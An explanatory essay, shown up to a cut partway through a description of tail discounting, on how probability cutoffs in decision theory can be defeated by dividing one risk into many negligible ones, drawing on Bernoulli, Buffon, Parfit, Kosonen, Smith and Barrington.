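# Dividing one risk into many negligible ones: the individuation problem for probability cutoffs

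## What a negligibility cutoff does and how dividing a risk defeats it

A negligibility cutoff, or de minimis threshold, is a probability below which a decision-maker may ignore a possible harm. Such cutoffs appear in moral philosophy, decision theory and hazard regulation. The idea is familiar from everyday life, where people drive to work and eat shellfish without weighing the remote chance that either will kill them.

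A cutoff applies to one risk at a time, and there is often more than one reasonable way to decide what counts as one risk. A one-in-ten chance of disaster is far above the cutoffs philosophers have proposed, but it may consist of a thousand or more smaller chances, each below the cutoff. Someone who checks these smaller chances one by one will ignore all of them, and so will ignore the whole risk. The individuation problem is that whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on what the person applying it counts as one risk.

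### The cutoff rule

The rule modifies expected utility theory, which is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Suppose a pedestrian can either look both ways before crossing a road or save a few seconds by stepping straight out. Each option is a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The possible outcomes are a safe crossing and a serious injury. The outcome depends on both the option chosen and the state of the world, such as whether a fast car is close by. If one is, a pedestrian who looks will wait for it to pass, but may be seriously injured by stepping straight out.

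The Effective Altruism Forum post "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" roughly estimates the chance of serious injury at 8 in a million for each crossing without looking, based on British injury figures and a guess that failing to look multiplies the risk by 100. The chance when looking first would then be about 8 in 100 million. We can compare the options by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, such as 1 for the saved seconds, 0 for an ordinary crossing and −1,000,000 for a serious injury. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Stepping straight out has an expected utility of about −7 and looking first has one of −0.08, so the pedestrian should look.

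Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives an exact statement of the simplest cutoff rule and calls it naive discounting. Choose a cutoff *t*. For each prospect, drop every outcome whose probability is below *t*. Then rescale the probabilities that remain so that they again add up to 1, and choose the prospect with the highest expected utility. In symbols, where *p(o)* is the probability of an outcome and *u(o)* its utility, the value of a prospect is

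Σ *p(o)u(o)* ÷ Σ *p(o)*,

with both sums running only over outcomes for which *p(o)* ≥ *t*. The division does the rescaling. It amounts to supposing that one of the non-negligible outcomes will occur. If no outcome reaches the cutoff, both sums are zero and the formula has no value at all.

A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 removes the injury from both of the pedestrian's prospects. Stepping straight out now scores 1 and looking first scores 0, so the advice flips. It would be the same if the injury were a thousand times worse, and it ignores the fact that one option is a hundred times more dangerous than the other. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) counts both effects among the drawbacks of excluding improbable states: the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk.

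### Why anyone wants a cutoff

One reason to adopt a cutoff is that nearly everything people do carries some minute chance of killing somebody. A moral theory that forbids any chance of killing, whatever the benefits, would forbid driving to the shops. A cutoff lets such a theory permit everyday activities whose risk falls below it.

The other reason is that without a cutoff, very small chances of very large stakes can determine a decision. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009. As Russell (2022) retells it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger who claims magical powers offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal does not believe him, but suppose he gives the stranger one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth. The offer is then worth a thousand happy days in expectation, which is more than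 the wallet is worth to him. If Pascal is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more days, and some promise will be large enough provided there is no upper limit to the utility Pascal can assign to them. With a cutoff, Pascal can treat the chance as zero and keep his wallet. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people who follow expected utility in such situations will very probably end up "poor and on death's door", and that very small probabilities should therefore count as zero whatever the utilities.

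The proposal began as an answer to a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, later known as the St. Petersburg game. In its simple version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 1 coin if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds half a coin to the expected winnings, so these are infinite, although no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. In a 1714 letter that appears in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Bernoulli answered that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected".

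Bernoulli already ran into the problem of counting in his later letters. In 1728 he considered a man who refuses to pay 20 coins to play because he thinks it impossible to win that much. The prizes above 20 coins are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their chances add up to 1/32, so Bernoulli argued that the man treats any chance up to 1/32 as nothing. That rules out the 16-coin prize too, because its chance is exactly 1/32, and the game is worth 2 coins. Bernoulli also tried taking the large prizes separately. The most likely of them has a chance of only 1/64, so the 16-coin prize still counts, and in a letter of 1732 he valued the same game for the same man at 2½ coins. He admitted that he did not know which reasoning was more just.

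### Buffon's day and other historical cutoffs

The French naturalist Buffon proposed a numerical cutoff in a 1777 essay, translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010). Buffon considered the fear of death the strongest fear and looked for a chance of death that nobody fears. He thought that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours, and he calculated from mortality tables that the odds against such a death were 10,189 to 1. He concluded that a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero. The historian Edward Gibbon replied in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* that people are calm about the coming day because they don't think about the risk. He asked whether we would feel easy if our name were on one of ten thousand tickets in a lottery to choose a victim for immediate death.

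Kosonen reports two further cutoffs. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, which was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. He thought nobody worries about that difference. Monton's cutoff is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, and he thinks the exact choice is partly up to the individual.

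Buffon's cutoff depends on the period he chose, which was one day. If the man's chance of dying stayed at 1 in 10,000 a day, it would come to about 3.6% over a year and 31% over ten years. If Buffon had asked about the next hour and the man had been just as calm, the cutoff would have been about 1 in 240,000. For a week, it would have been about 1 in 1,430. Nothing in the argument makes a day the right period to use. Condorcet's figure also depends on a choice of period.

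Buffon did consider a repeated chance, but he drew a different conclusion from it. He imagined a daily lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks, and a man who buys a ticket every morning. To cure him of hope, Buffon wrote, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before he won. The bet is roughly fair, since the man's chances of dying and of winning on any given day are almost equal. But it only concerns which happens first, and over a long enough run neither is improbable. A player who survives nineteen years of daily tickets has had about an even chance of winning. Someone who values each ticket at nothing and adds up the values will also value all nineteen years of tickets at nothing.

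### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a person runs *n* independent risks, each with probability *p*. The chance of escaping any one of them is 1 − *p*, and the chance of escaping all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one strikes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The total risk is close to *n* times *p* while it is small. It then grows more slowly, because some of the later risks would affect only people who have already suffered the harm. A million independent risks of one in a million combine to give a total risk of about 63%, as do ten thousand independent risks of one in ten thousand.

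Independence matters here. If the risks always strike together, running a million of them is no worse than running one. If they are mutually exclusive, so that at most one can occur, the total is exactly *n* times *p*. That makes exclusive pieces slightly more efficient for anyone who wants to hide a risk. To bring a 10% risk under Buffon's cutoff takes 1,054 equal independent pieces, or 1,001 equal exclusive ones. (A thousand exclusive pieces would each sit exactly at the cutoff, and naive discounting drops only what falls below it.)

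| Cutoff | Basis | Independent pieces that hide a 10% risk | Exclusive pieces that hide a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 dies within a day | 1,054 | 1,001 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Difference in daily risk of death at 47 and at 37 | 15,253 | 14,477 |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | About fifty tails in a row | About 211 trillion | About 200 trillion |

A lower cutoff raises the number of pieces and does nothing else to prevent the division.

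Dividing a risk into mutually exclusive outcomes can defeat the rule within a single decision. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Its expected utility is −91, and naive discounting gives the same value because both outcomes are well above the cutoff. Now suppose that any one of 1,001 equally likely faults could cause the disaster, and an analyst lists each fault as a separate outcome. Each has a probability just under 1 in 10,000. The rule drops all of them, rescales the 90% to 100%, and values the project at 10, even though the project is as dangerous as before.

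When a risk is divided into independent pieces, the pieces are usually spread across many decisions. A manager who approves 1,054 separate operations, each with slightly less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, can meet the cutoff every time and still face a 10% chance that at least one operation ends in disaster.

### Parfit's reactors

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known use of this arithmetic against cutoffs, in two distinct arguments about nuclear engineers. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, replied to essays arguing that someone who tries to maximize expected utility should ignore very tiny chances, and so has no reason to vote. He granted that a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person may not be worth a rational agent's attention. But most of us believe, he wrote, that it would not be irrational for a nuclear engineer to think about the same chance of killing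 a million people. The large number of people roughly cancels out the small chance, so the expected number of deaths is one.

That argument depends on the size of the stakes. A defender of cutoffs can reject it, because a cutoff like Monton's is meant to apply however large the stakes are, and anyone troubled by Pascal's mugging already doubts whether large stakes can make up for a low probability.

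Three years later, in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit added repetition. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignore every chance at or below one in a million. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many reactors, this risk will before long have been run a million times, and there would "fairly soon be a catastrophe". For example, a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk 100,000 times a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is about 63%.

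This is much harder for a defender of cutoffs to reject, because nobody who ignores improbable disasters means to ignore one that will more likely than not happen by the end of next week. Parfit concluded that when people will take a chance very many times, they should include its actual probability in the calculation, however small. A defender who wants to keep the cutoff has to say that the engineers applied it to the wrong thing and should have considered the risk for the reactor, the fleet, or the year. Monton replies in this way, arguing that a person should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

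### Five ways to divide a risk

One can divide a risk by outcome, act, period, agent or person. The analyst's list of faults divides a risk by outcome. Considering each crossing of a road without looking separately divides it by act. Each crossing carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, far below Buffon's cutoff, but crossing this way once a day for sixty years carries about a 16% chance.

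Kosonen gives an example of dividing a risk by period in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics carry a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next hundred years. The chance that a pandemic causes one between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 is tiny, as is the chance in the next hour. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figure comes to about 1 in 26 million per hour, below both Buffon's cutoff and Condorcet's. The risk per period falls below even Monton's cutoff if the periods are shorter than about 47 microseconds. Kosonen calls it mad to ignore a high total risk because the risk in each period is tiny, but finds it difficult to see how naive discounting can avoid doing so.

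Her thesis illustrates division among agents with an asteroid on course for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance to save the small cost of trying, the asteroid almost certainly hits, although enough attempts together would probably have stopped it. The last way to divide a risk is by the people exposed to it. If someone fires a gun into the air above a dense crowd at a celebration, the falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but very likely to hit somebody.

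A risk can also be divided in several ways at once. Parfit's engineers split theirs by component and by day, and also by agent if each reactor has a different operator.

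## Dividing a risk by describing its outcomes more finely

A person can divide a risk by outcome without changing what she does. Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* describes a homeowner who is thinking of drilling into a wall to hang a painting. Of the houses built in the same area at around the same time, 1 in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of these contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, which is equally harmful. The homeowner ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000.

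If she lists the release of asbestos dust as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000 and she has to consider it. If she lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and she can ignore both. Suppose the utilities are 1 for a safely hung painting, −100,000 for a release of asbestos, and 0 for leaving the wall alone. Under naive discounting, drilling has a value of about −9 when asbestos is a single outcome, so she should leave the wall alone. When blue and brown dust are listed separately, drilling has a value of 1, so she should drill. The expected utility of drilling is about −9 however she lists the outcomes.

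The wall and the odds that it contains asbestos are the same in both cases. A homeowner who didn't know that asbestos comes in different colours would not be allowed to drill. Once a neighbour told her, she could, although the news gives her no reason to feel safer. Smith calls this the disjunction problem, because "blue or brown" is a disjunction (an either-or statement) and is more probable than either of its parts. Ignoring blue asbestos and also ignoring brown asbestos amounts to ignoring asbestos, which the same rule forbids.

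### When every outcome falls below the cutoff

Drilling can also release plaster, wood or concrete. Smith points out that someone who noted the exact quantity and chemical composition of the dust could distinguish millions of possible outcomes, each with a probability below the cutoff. Naive discounting would then ignore all of them and leave the value of drilling undefined, because the homeowner would have to suppose that she drills and none of the possible outcomes occurs.

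The rule can also go wrong before it reaches that point. Suppose she keeps asbestos as one outcome but divides the harmless result into 14,999 equally likely amounts of plaster dust. Each amount has a probability just below 1 in 15,000, so the rule drops them all. Asbestos is the only outcome left, so rescaling raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1.

| How she describes the results of drilling | Outcomes the rule keeps | Value of drilling |
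|---|---|---|
| Asbestos; no asbestos | Both | About −9 |
| Blue asbestos; brown asbestos; no asbestos | No asbestos | 1 |
| Asbestos; 14,999 kinds of harmless result | Asbestos | −100,000 |
| Blue asbestos; brown asbestos; 14,999 kinds of harmless result | None | Undefined |

Almost any harm can also be described more finely by adding the time at which it happens. Kosonen, for example, divides an existential catastrophe by the hour. Ord estimates the total risk of such a catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. Someone deciding today whether to pay for prevention could list each hour's catastrophe as a separate outcome, with a probability of about 1 in 5.3 million if the risk is evenly spread. Kosonen rejects any way of choosing the right description that would have people ignore a total risk of 1 in 6.

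Describing outcomes more finely can make even a near-certain harm negligible under a cutoff. Suppose a poison has a 99.9% chance of killing whoever drinks it within a week, and is equally likely to do so in any of the week's 10,080 minutes. The chance of dying in a particular minute is then slightly less than 1 in 10,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. Naive discounting therefore ignores all the possible deaths, keeps the 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, and values the drink as if it were safe. *Against the de minimis principle* presents this kind of result as one side of a dilemma. Either a cutoff requires people to ignore risks that they should not ignore, even a person's sure death, or people with ordinary limits on their reasoning and information cannot use it.

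### Why no cutoff survives splitting

A different cutoff would not help, and a short proof shows why. Suppose a decision rule gives each outcome a weight *w(p)* that depends only on the outcome's probability *p*, so that an outcome with utility *u* adds *w(p)* times *u* to the value of the prospect. Expected utility theory sets *w(p)* = *p*. A cutoff rule does the same for probabilities at or above the cutoff *t*, but sets *w(p)* = 0 for lower probabilities.

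Now require that splitting a harm into two equally bad parts, with probabilities *p* and *q*, makes no difference to the total. This means that

*w(p + q)u* = *w(p)u* + *w(q)u*,

and dividing by *u* gives

*w(p + q)* = *w(p)* + *w(q)*.

If we split a harm that is certain to happen into *n* equally likely parts, the same requirement gives *w*(1) = *n* × *w*(1/*n*). When *n* is large enough that 1/*n* is below the cutoff, each part has a weight of zero, so *w*(1) is also zero and the harm counts for nothing. A cutoff rule can therefore meet the requirement only if it ignores every harm, however probable.

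We can also work out which weights do meet it. Let a certain outcome have a weight of 1. Splitting it into *n* equally likely parts gives *w*(1/*n*) = 1/*n*, and combining *m* of these parts gives *w*(*m/n*) = *m/n*. This covers every probability that is a ratio of whole numbers. Other probabilities, such as 1/√2, lie between ratios that are as close together as we like. If weights are never negative, a larger probability never has a smaller weight, because adding *q* to *p* adds *w(q)* to the weight. The weight of 1/√2 must then lie between the weights of any two ratios on either side of it, and only 1/√2 itself meets that condition for every such pair. So *w(p)* = *p* for every probability, as in expected utility theory.

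The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' weighted utilities.
- The weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and on nothing else.
- Weights are never negative, and a certain outcome has a weight of 1.
- It is possible to split any probability into two smaller ones.

Some of these assumptions matter less than others. If an outcome that is certain had a weight of 2, every weight would double and the ranking of prospects would stay the same. The argument against cutoffs doesn't depend on the assumption about negative weights, because zeros add up to zero.

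Naive discounting does not quite satisfy the second assumption, because it rescales the weights after dropping outcomes, and the rescaling depends on what else is in the prospect. The argument still applies, because rescaling divides every weight in a prospect by the same number and so does not change the ratio between the weight of the harm and the weight of everything else. That ratio must stay the same if splitting the harm is to make no difference to the prospect's value. Splitting the harm does not affect the other outcomes, so before rescaling, the parts of the harm must together weigh as much as the whole did. In the asbestos case, the whole weighs 1/10,000 before rescaling and the two parts weigh nothing.

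Expected utility passes an even stricter test. Smith proves that it gives the same answer for coarse and fine descriptions even when the parts are not equally bad, provided that the utility of the coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of its parts' utilities. If blue asbestos had a utility of −120,000 and brown asbestos −80,000, they would contribute −6 and −4 to the value of drilling, for a total of −10. A single asbestos outcome with a utility of −100,000 would also contribute −10.

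### The same fault in prospect theory

Psychologists encountered a version of this problem when they tried to describe how people actually choose. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, in which people replace the probability of each outcome with a separate decision weight. Small probabilities usually get more weight than they should, which helps explain why someone might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

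Weights of this kind can favour an option that is plainly worse. Suppose someone gives a weight of 3% to a 1% chance and a weight of 4% to a 2% chance, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. One number is drawn from a hundred. The first ticket pays $100 on either of two numbers, so its value is 4. The second pays $100 on one of those numbers and $99 on the other, so its value is 3 + 2.97, or 5.97, even though it never pays more than the first ticket and sometimes pays less. Preferring the second ticket violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. The original theory let people combine identical prizes before weighting them, but that doesn't prevent the violation here because the prizes differ by a dollar.

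The economist John Quiggin proposed a way around this in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted a similar one in their revised theory ten years later. In these rank-dependent theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the ranking from worst to best as well as on its probability. One version, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each improvement on it. If the outcomes from worst to best are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the value of a prospect is

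*u*(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(*P*ᵢ) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum starts from the second outcome, *P*ᵢ is the chance of getting *x*ᵢ or something ranked above it, and *r* is a function that turns this chance into a weight.

Splitting asbestos into blue and brown does not change the value this formula gives. The split adds a step from blue to brown, but the two are equally bad, so the extra term is zero. The step from asbestos to a safely hung painting still has the weight *r*(0.9999). The proof does not apply to this theory because the theory drops the assumption that an outcome's weight depends only on its own probability. A cutoff can also drop that assumption, as tail discounting does by ignoring only a small probability at each end of the ranking.

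### Looking for the right description

A defender of naive discounting could accept that its results depend on how outcomes are described and argue that one description is the right one. The most detailed description is a natural candidate because it contains the most information. It also comes closest to what the statistician Leonard Savage called a "grand world" model, which includes every detail that might matter to the decision. Smith notes that this reply would at least settle the asbestos case, in favour of drilling. But with enough detail, every outcome's probability falls below the cutoff, and the rule gives no guidance on drilling or any other choice. A defender who chooses a less detailed description would need some reason, other than avoiding that result, to leave out known details.

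Kosonen considers a more promising principle, which she calls Individuation by Preference. It treats two outcomes as different only if the person choosing prefers one to the other. The homeowner does not care which colour of asbestos she breathes, so blue and brown count as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and she should not drill. The 14,999 amounts of plaster dust also do not make outcomes different, as long as she is indifferent between them.

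However, people have preferences between most disasters. As Kosonen notes, human extinction on 16 February differs slightly in value from extinction on 15 February because of what happens during the extra day, so the principle treats them as two outcomes. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* she makes the same point about seconds, each of which could add a little utility to the world. The principle therefore still allows a catastrophe to be divided hour by hour, however high the total risk.

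She contrasts her principle with one from the philosopher John Broome, who separates outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's principle would stop someone from dividing a risk because of an irrational preference, such as preferring blue dust to equally deadly brown dust. But the risk of extinction could still be divided, since it is rational to prefer that humanity has another good day.

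Barrington shows that a small difference in value between outcomes can be enough to divide a risk into negligible ones. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile, and each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting an occupied building, and probabilities below 0.3% are ignored. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris has to consider his 0.4% risk, so he must not fire. Doris has two outcomes with a probability of 0.2% each, so she ignores both and may fire. Barrington stresses that each commander has described their own situation appropriately. Because the two situations differ, a rule for choosing between descriptions of the same situation would not remove the problem.

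The problem gets worse if Doris's two buildings contain 100 and 101 people. Her test is then at least as dangerous as Boris's wherever the missile lands, and more dangerous if it hits the fuller building. Yet if we separate outcomes by their value, she is still permitted to fire and he is not.

### Moving the cutoff

Separating outcomes by preference can also leave every outcome below the cutoff, if there are enough possible levels of utility. Kosonen suggests that people could respond by lowering the cutoff until some outcomes reach it. Barrington similarly considers having Doris halve her cutoff because she has divided the malfunction into two. This would forbid both commanders from firing.

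Barrington objects to moving cutoffs with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a chance of malfunctioning just below 0.3%. Under the original cutoff, he can ignore this chance and fire. Now suppose he will also receive one of a thousand prizes, each with a different value, if the test goes well. This divides the safe result into a thousand outcomes with a probability of just under 0.1% each, so no outcome reaches the cutoff. Any cutoff low enough to include the prizes also includes the malfunction, which is about three times as likely as any one of them. So Morris may fire if no prize is offered, but not if he would also receive a prize when the test goes well.

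Lowering the cutoff does not always help. Kosonen imagines an ideally sharp dart that lands somewhere on a dartboard where every point has a different utility. The board has infinitely many points, so the chance of hitting any one may be zero, even though the dart is certain to hit one. Any cutoff above zero then drops every outcome. With a cutoff of zero, the person is no longer ignoring small probabilities, and naive discounting still cannot calculate a value by adding up points with a probability of zero. Expected utility theory handles the case by averaging over areas of the board. Kosonen allows that a defender might not worry about such cases, because they are rare in practice.

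The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that a defender of cutoffs can average over areas too. Each point has neighbours, and a large enough group of neighbouring points has a probability above the cutoff. So the defender can group points before applying the cutoff.

The difficulty is how far to take this merging. If the rule merges every improbable outcome with its neighbours until each group reaches the cutoff, and gives each group the probability-weighted average utility of its members, then it never ignores anything. It gives the same values as expected utility theory, so Pascal must again hand his wallet to the mugger. To avoid this, the rule has to merge the points on the dartboard but not the mugger's reward, and the cutoff cannot distinguish them because both are below it.

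### A cutoff relative to other outcomes

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends moral theories in which some considerations always come before lesser ones, such as a person's life before the trivial pleasures of any number of others. To help these theories deal with risk, Lee-Stronach lets a person ignore a possibility only if it is sufficiently improbable compared with its alternatives, for example if its probability is less than a certain fraction of that of the most probable alternative. The most probable outcome can never be ignored under this rule, so a finite list always has at least one outcome left to consider.

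But the test's result still depends on how the outcomes are described. Smith points out that if someone divides everything that might happen into equally probable outcomes, none of them is improbable compared with the others. The rule then ignores no outcomes and agrees with expected utility theory.

Barrington shows that a single split can change a verdict. Suppose an act has a 99.8% chance of being safe and a 0.2% chance of breaking an absolute duty, and a person may ignore any possibility less than 0.3% as probable as the most likely one. Breaking the duty is about 0.2% as probable as safety, so she can ignore it. If she divides safety into two equally likely versions, breaking the duty is about 0.4% as probable as either of them, and the act is forbidden. Dividing safety into enough equally likely versions would forbid an act with any chance of breaking the duty, however small.

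A relative cutoff also doesn't solve the original asbestos problem. Suppose the homeowner ignores any outcome less than 1/15,000 as probable as the likeliest one, which is finding no asbestos. The likeliest outcome has a probability of 0.9999, so the relative cutoff is almost the same as the old one. She still has to consider asbestos if she describes it as one outcome, but can ignore it if she divides it into two.

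### Does a cutoff always depend on the partition?

A partition divides the possibilities into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Barrington argues that any theory that ignores improbable states will be sensitive to the partition, because someone can always divide a probable state into parts that are each below the cutoff. Expected utility theory avoids the problem because it counts every part, and the probabilities of the parts always add up to the probability of the original state. A theory with a cutoff removes each part before adding them up, so it can ignore the whole state even though the state is probable.

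This is convincing for rules that check each state or outcome by its own probability, and the proof above gives the same result for a broad class of them. The proof does not apply to rules that use an outcome's rank. Smith proposes deciding what to ignore by normic risk instead of probability. Normic risk measures how much special explanation an outcome would need.

Barrington also suggests that people with absolute duties could avoid this problem by considering the total probability that an act will break a duty, instead of checking the states one at a time. They would rule out any act for which this total was too high and choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. Doris would add her two 0.2% chances and get 0.4%, the same as Boris, however many buildings her missile might hit.

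Adding up the chances works here because killing 99 people and killing 101 people both break the same duty. Many other harms vary only by degree. Any asbestos exposure is bad and more is worse, so anyone calculating the total probability of "serious" exposure has to decide how much is serious. A slightly stricter definition could move the total across the cutoff. Ranking the outcomes by severity avoids this choice, because a person can then consider, for every level of harm, the chance of an outcome at least that bad.

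## Ignoring improbable outcomes, states or tails, and the principles each rule breaks

Tail discounting, the cutoff rule that best handles redescribed outcomes, is based on ranking outcomes by severity. It is easiest to understand as the last in a series of changes to naive discounting, each of which fixes a fault in the rule before it. Some of these faults have nothing to do with splitting. For example, even when everyone agrees on how to describe the outcomes, naive discounting can value an option as highly as one that is plainly better.

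### Two paints for a playground

*Against the de minimis principle* describes a committee choosing paint for a playground. A risk analyst ranks the paints only by their effect on health. One paint is harmless. The other is the same except that it contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. Suppose the chance that the paint will give a child cancer is below the cutoff. Naive discounting ignores this outcome and gives both paints the same value, so the committee may choose either.

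This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. The harmless paint is better if a vulnerable child comes to the playground, and the paints are equally good otherwise. The same rule would let the committee turn down a safety measure that costs nothing, as long as the risk is small enough.

The analyst in the example considers only health because one option can easily dominate another when people compare them on a single criterion. Otherwise, someone might object that real options never dominate each other, because they always differ in price or convenience.

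A simple repair is to rule out every dominated option before applying the cutoff to the rest. Monton proposes adding dominance to the rule. Kosonen finds a two-step rule of this kind ad hoc, but allows that some people may accept it because it fits their intuitions. The repair doesn't prevent someone from dividing one risk into many negligible ones. For Smith's homeowner, drilling is better than leaving the wall alone if there is no asbestos and worse if there is. Neither option dominates, so the homeowner can still treat the risk of asbestos as negligible by listing each colour of asbestos separately.

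### Using the ignored outcomes to break ties

Kosonen's lexical discounting deals with the paints more directly. It compares options by naive discounting first, and uses their ordinary expected utilities only to break ties. The two paints tie under naive discounting, and the harmless one has the higher expected utility, so the committee should choose it.

This works only when there is a tie. Kosonen shows what can happen without one, using two options that we can treat as lottery tickets. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

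| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Basic ticket | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Better ticket | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The tickets are identical except that the better one pays $90 more if the number is 50. Kosonen uses an unrealistically high cutoff of 0.03 to keep the arithmetic simple.

The basic ticket has a 0.5 chance of paying $10 and a 0.01 chance of paying $100. Lexical discounting drops the $100 outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the ticket's value is 0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.99, or about 5.05. The better ticket has a 0.49 chance of paying $10 and a 0.02 chance of paying $100. The $100 outcome is still below the cutoff, so this ticket's value is 0.49 × 10 ÷ 0.98 = 5. The rule therefore ranks the basic ticket higher, even though the better ticket dominates it. Without a cutoff, the expected utilities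 are 6 for the basic ticket and 6.9 for the better one, but the rule uses these only to break ties, and 5.05 and 5 are not tied.

The trouble comes from the number 50. On the basic ticket, it is part of a 50% chance of $10, which is large enough to count. Raising its prize to $100 makes it a separate 1% outcome, which the rule drops, so under the rule the improvement only removes a 1% chance of $10. Someone following the rule would pay up to five cents to swap the better ticket for the basic one, even if the prize for 50 were a million dollars.

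### Ignoring improbable states

The rule made this mistake because it dropped the number 50 from one ticket but not the other. State discounting avoids this by ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes, so it drops the same states from both options. For the tickets, it drops the numbers 50 and 51. Both tickets then have equal chances of paying $10 or nothing, so each has a value of 5, and the tie-break picks the better ticket.

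However, the person choosing now has to decide what counts as one state. Kosonen considers merging states whenever none of the options gives a different utility in one than in the other. This seems sensible, but it can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the machine again draws a number from 1 to 100, the cutoff is 0.02, and there are three options:

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
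| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

If we compare A with B, each option pays the same on 1 as on 2, so the two numbers form one state with a probability of 0.02, which is just enough to count. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so A is better. If we compare B with C, the number 1 is a state of its own with a probability of 0.01, so we ignore it. B then pays $10 and C pays $1, so B is better. If we compare C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and we ignore both. C then pays $1 and A pays nothing, so C is better. These rankings form a cycle, so someone who holds them would have no best option to choose, and might pay for each swap only to end up with the option they started with.

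We could instead divide the states once for all three options together. The numbers 1 and 2 are then separate states, because C pays different amounts for them. We ignore both, so B is best. But if C were not available, A would be better than B. Someone could therefore make A's chance of winning, or a chance of disaster, negligible just by adding an option that nobody will choose.

State discounting can also violate stochastic dominance. Suppose the two tickets pay out on separate coin tosses instead of the same number. The basic ticket's coin has a 0.5 chance of heads and a 0.01 chance of landing on its edge, while the better ticket's coin has chances of 0.49 and 0.02. Heads pays $10, the edge pays $100 and tails pays nothing, so each ticket has the same chance of each prize as before. With a cutoff of 0.03, the rule ignores any state in which either coin lands on its edge. If neither does,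 the basic ticket's coin is slightly more likely to land heads, so the expected values are again $5.05 and $5, and the rule ranks the basic ticket higher. Yet both tickets have a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, and the better one has twice the chance of paying $100.

Kosonen also tries comparing each option separately with doing nothing. This prevents cycles, because the other options no longer affect how the states are divided. But as under lexical discounting, the number 50 counts in evaluating the basic ticket but not the better one, so the rule still prefers the dominated ticket.

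### Ignoring the tails

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, proposed that anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities should ignore only outcomes that are unusually good or bad for the prospect in question. They called this tail discounting, after the thin ends or "tails" of a probability distribution. In Kosonen's exact version, with a cutoff *t*, it works like this:

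1. List the prospect's outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Remove a probability of *t* from the worst end and the same amount from the best end, taking only part of an outcome where necessary.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2*t*, so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the expected utility using these probabilities.
5. Choose the option with the highest result, and break ties by ordinary expected utility.

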